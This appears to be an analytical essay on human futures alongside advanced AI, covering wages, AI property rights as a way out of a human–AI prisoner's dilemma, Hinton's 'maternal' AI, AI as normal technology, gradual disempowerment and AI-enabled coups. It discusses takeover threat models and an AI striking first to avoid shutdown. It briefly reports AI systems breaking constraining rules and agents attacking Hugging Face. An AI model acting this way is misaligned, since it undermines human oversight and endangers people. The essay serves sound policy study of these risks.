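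Horses are a discouraging precedent for human workers. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries did the same work more cheaply. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses horses to argue that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, acknowledges that average wages rose through two centuries of automation, but warns that this may not continue once machines can replace people in every task.

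Unlike horses, people can own things. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that the comparison with horses is wrong. One reply is that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid, and that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today even though they can trade. Someone who owns the land that feeds her doesn't need a high wage, and if she owns more than she needs, she can rent out the rest at the high price AI has created. In such a world, people's survival would depend much less on their skills than on what they own and whether the AI respects their ownership.

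### Contracts and property for machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose that the law should give AI systems a reason to respect ownership. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems with different goals are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other side does, even though both would lose a great deal in the conflict.

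The following numbers illustrate the trap. They show what one side gets, and the other side faces the same choice.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Attacking earns a side one more point whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Fear makes this worse. Rendall and colleagues describe how people might worry that an AI was about to gain the upper hand while the AI expected them to shut it down, giving both a reason to strike first.

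Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, the basic private-law rights that corporations already have. Merely protecting AI systems from needless harm, as the law protects some animals, would have little effect, according to an earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Economic rights would let humans and AI systems make many small deals that benefit both, and each side would lose those benefits by destroying the other.

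If trade added two points to each side's score in the table when both kept the peace, mutual peace would be worth 5 to each side. Attacking a peaceful partner would still be worth 4, so peace would be the best reply to peace. But attacking would still be the best reply to an attack, so each side would also need to be confident that the other would keep the peace.

The proposal assumes that the AI has its own goals, which may conflict with ours, and that the gap in power is small enough to make war costly for both sides. If the AI became so strong that it could gain six points from an attack at no risk, trade worth two points would no longer restrain it. A very capable AI might also gain almost nothing from trading with people, as the example of the reports shows. It could also ignore a court that had no means of enforcing its judgments.

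Property rights would also give AI systems some of the access they now lack, because a system that can own a company and hire people faces fewer bottlenecks. The proposal is therefore most useful while AI systems are strong enough to threaten people but not to defeat them, and it might shorten that period.

### Mothers and infants

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can stay in charge by force or by law. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He thinks people should instead be like babies with an AI mother that wants to protect them, Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal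 instincts'*. Rogelberg adds that a baby and its mother are the only example Hinton can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

Hinton assumes that the gap in power will be too wide for people to manage, so what happens to them depends on the AI's motives. He proposes building AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. One advantage is that this care wouldn't depend on people remaining useful or dangerous to the AI.

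Nobody knows how to give a machine such an instinct reliably. Natural selection produced maternal care over millions of years because mothers who neglected their infants left fewer descendants. A developer who rewards an AI system for caring behaviour might get a system that cares about people, or one that only aims to make them look contented.

Weak care might be enough if the AI had to give up very little. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could use all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. But it would first have to build the equipment to collect that light, probably starting with the materials and energy on Earth. Sparing Earth would therefore require the greatest sacrifice in the early years, and people would have to survive those years to benefit from any later generosity.

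Even successful care would have drawbacks. Hinton prefers "AI mothers" to AI assistants because people can dismiss an assistant but not their own mother (TechCentral.ie, 2026). If developers got the maternal instinct slightly wrong, people still couldn't dismiss the AI. An AI that valued safety too highly might forbid mountaineering, alcohol and childbirth. Children eventually grow up and make their own decisions, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence and gain that independence.

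### AI as a tool

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea that humans will live beside anything like a separate species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They think people can and should keep control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing capability from power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say this distinction rebuts the idea that human labour will be superfluous in a world with "superintelligent" AI. A system may become far better than any person at solving problems while organisations still decide which accounts it can open and which machines it can operate. Auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and narrow permissions can limit its power without making it less capable.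 Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

They also expect change to be slow, and think the full economic effects will take decades. Inventing a method, building a useful product with it and getting people to adopt the product happen at different speeds. The study of GitHub developers supports this view, since AI tools raised the amount of code much more than the number of finished releases.

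On this view, AI may become far more capable than humans, but humans remain more powerful or nearly as powerful. The AI's motives then matter much less, because a badly motivated system with few permissions can do only limited damage.

A critic in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* asks what role would be left for people. When machines replaced muscle power in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that needed their brains. If machines replace brain power too, people may have nothing similar to move to. Controlling AI is itself brain work, and a firm that lets one AI system supervise another will be faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person to do it. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is slow in fields where safety matters and that tests often misjudge how useful a system is, but still says AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier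 technology.

Narrow permissions also work only if systems stay within them. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems have already knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them, and to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These failures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect accidents, and engineers made aircraft and power stations safer by learning from accidents. But AI systems, unlike aircraft, may look for gaps in their safety procedures.

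Narayanan and Kapoor reject the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which AI improves very quickly from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and they don't try to describe the world after the period they consider. Their essay therefore explains well why people may keep control for some time, but it is much less informative about what happens if AI eventually does most of the supervising.

### Losing influence without a fight

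*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might give up control a little at a time. This could happen even if no single system had a decisive lead, no AI wanted power, and each system did exactly what its owner asked. People would lose power relative to economies and governments that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why societies serve human interests. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Societies also depend on human work, which they think may matter more than voting. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and household spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, which they get mainly because companies need their work.

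If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose the income they earned from it. A company that keeps people in charge out of principle will lose customers to one that doesn't, so individual employers can't stop this even if they regret it. Workers can no longer use the threat of a strike, and families have less to spend.

The effects then spread to government. Suppose a state collects 80% of its revenue from workers and 20% from AI companies. If half the workers refuse to pay, it loses 40% of its revenue. If the shares are reversed, it loses only 10%, and can probably make that up by taxing the companies a little more. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded mainly by AI companies with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

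People also have influence because governments depend on human soldiers and police. Troops ordered to fire on protesters may refuse, partly because their own families may be in the crowd. Automated weapons remove that risk for the government, and better surveillance helps it stop protests before they start. Governments have reasons to adopt both, since a rival state with an automated army might otherwise defeat them.

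Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Voters would then find it harder to understand what their government was doing, and a government that ignored them would have less to fear.

The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could solve the economic problem while making the political one worse. Citizens would depend on the state for income instead of funding it through their taxes, which would give the state leverage over them.

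People might lose power and still be richer than they are today, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Here too, trade fails to protect people, even if nobody breaks a contract.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this scenario hardly fight back. In the scenario, feedback always makes things worse, but in the past people have also organised against technologies and changed how societies used them. Jedlička expects serious social conflict as AI spreads, or even before, because people respond to what they believe is coming. His example is a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly lead to strikes, bans or new political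 movements long before AI had taken most jobs.

That is a good objection to treating the decline as automatic. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate it, arguing that people might notice the decline and still fail to stop it, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. Which side is right may depend on timing, since a general strike is a powerful threat only while people do most of the work. Conflict could also go badly, and Jedlička claims only that it makes more outcomes possible, not that people would win.

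The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work but have a lot of political influence, because they vote. Both examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. But these governments still depend on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so the examples don't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

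### A few people with obedient machines

If soldiers and officials lost their influence, seizing power would also become easier. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. They consider the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officers the most likely to try, and think a takeover could happen even in established democracies.

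The gap in power could also be between the people who control the best AI systems and everyone else. This danger does not require AI to have harmful goals of its own, because an obedient system is enough. Making AI do what its operators want would therefore remove the danger of AI pursuing its own goals, but not this one.

Today even a dictator needs thousands of people to fight, run the government and keep quiet, and a coup can fail because too many of them refuse. AI systems that surpassed human experts in strategy, weapons design and hacking could do much of that work. Davidson and colleagues add that someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, and that senior officials could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. They recommend checking systems for hidden loyalties, sharing the best ones among several parties, and having governments buy AI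 for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

The strongest reason to doubt that a small group could use AI to seize power is that no group may keep its advantage for long. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that rival companies quickly match each other's systems and that openly available models eventually catch up, so a would-be dictator would face opponents with similar tools. But it also warns that when powerful hacking tools spread, fewer people are needed to cause serious political disruption, and that a small group might not need overwhelming force if it acted at the right moment. A coup may take only days, so even a brief lead could be enough.

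Precautions can also become a way to gain power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggests that leaders who fear a coup might put their own allies in charge of AI companies or speed up a race with a foreign rival. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that limiting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations would also concentrate power. Developers could instead train systems to refuse to help with a coup, but a system that can refuse orders on principle has some independence, and people would have to trust its judgment.

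Rule by a few people would be easier to predict than rule by an unfamiliar mind, because the rulers would have human needs and perhaps some sympathy for others. They would also be mortal, and many dictatorships have ended or softened when the dictator died or his officers deserted him. But machines that never desert could keep carrying out a dictator's instructions after his death.
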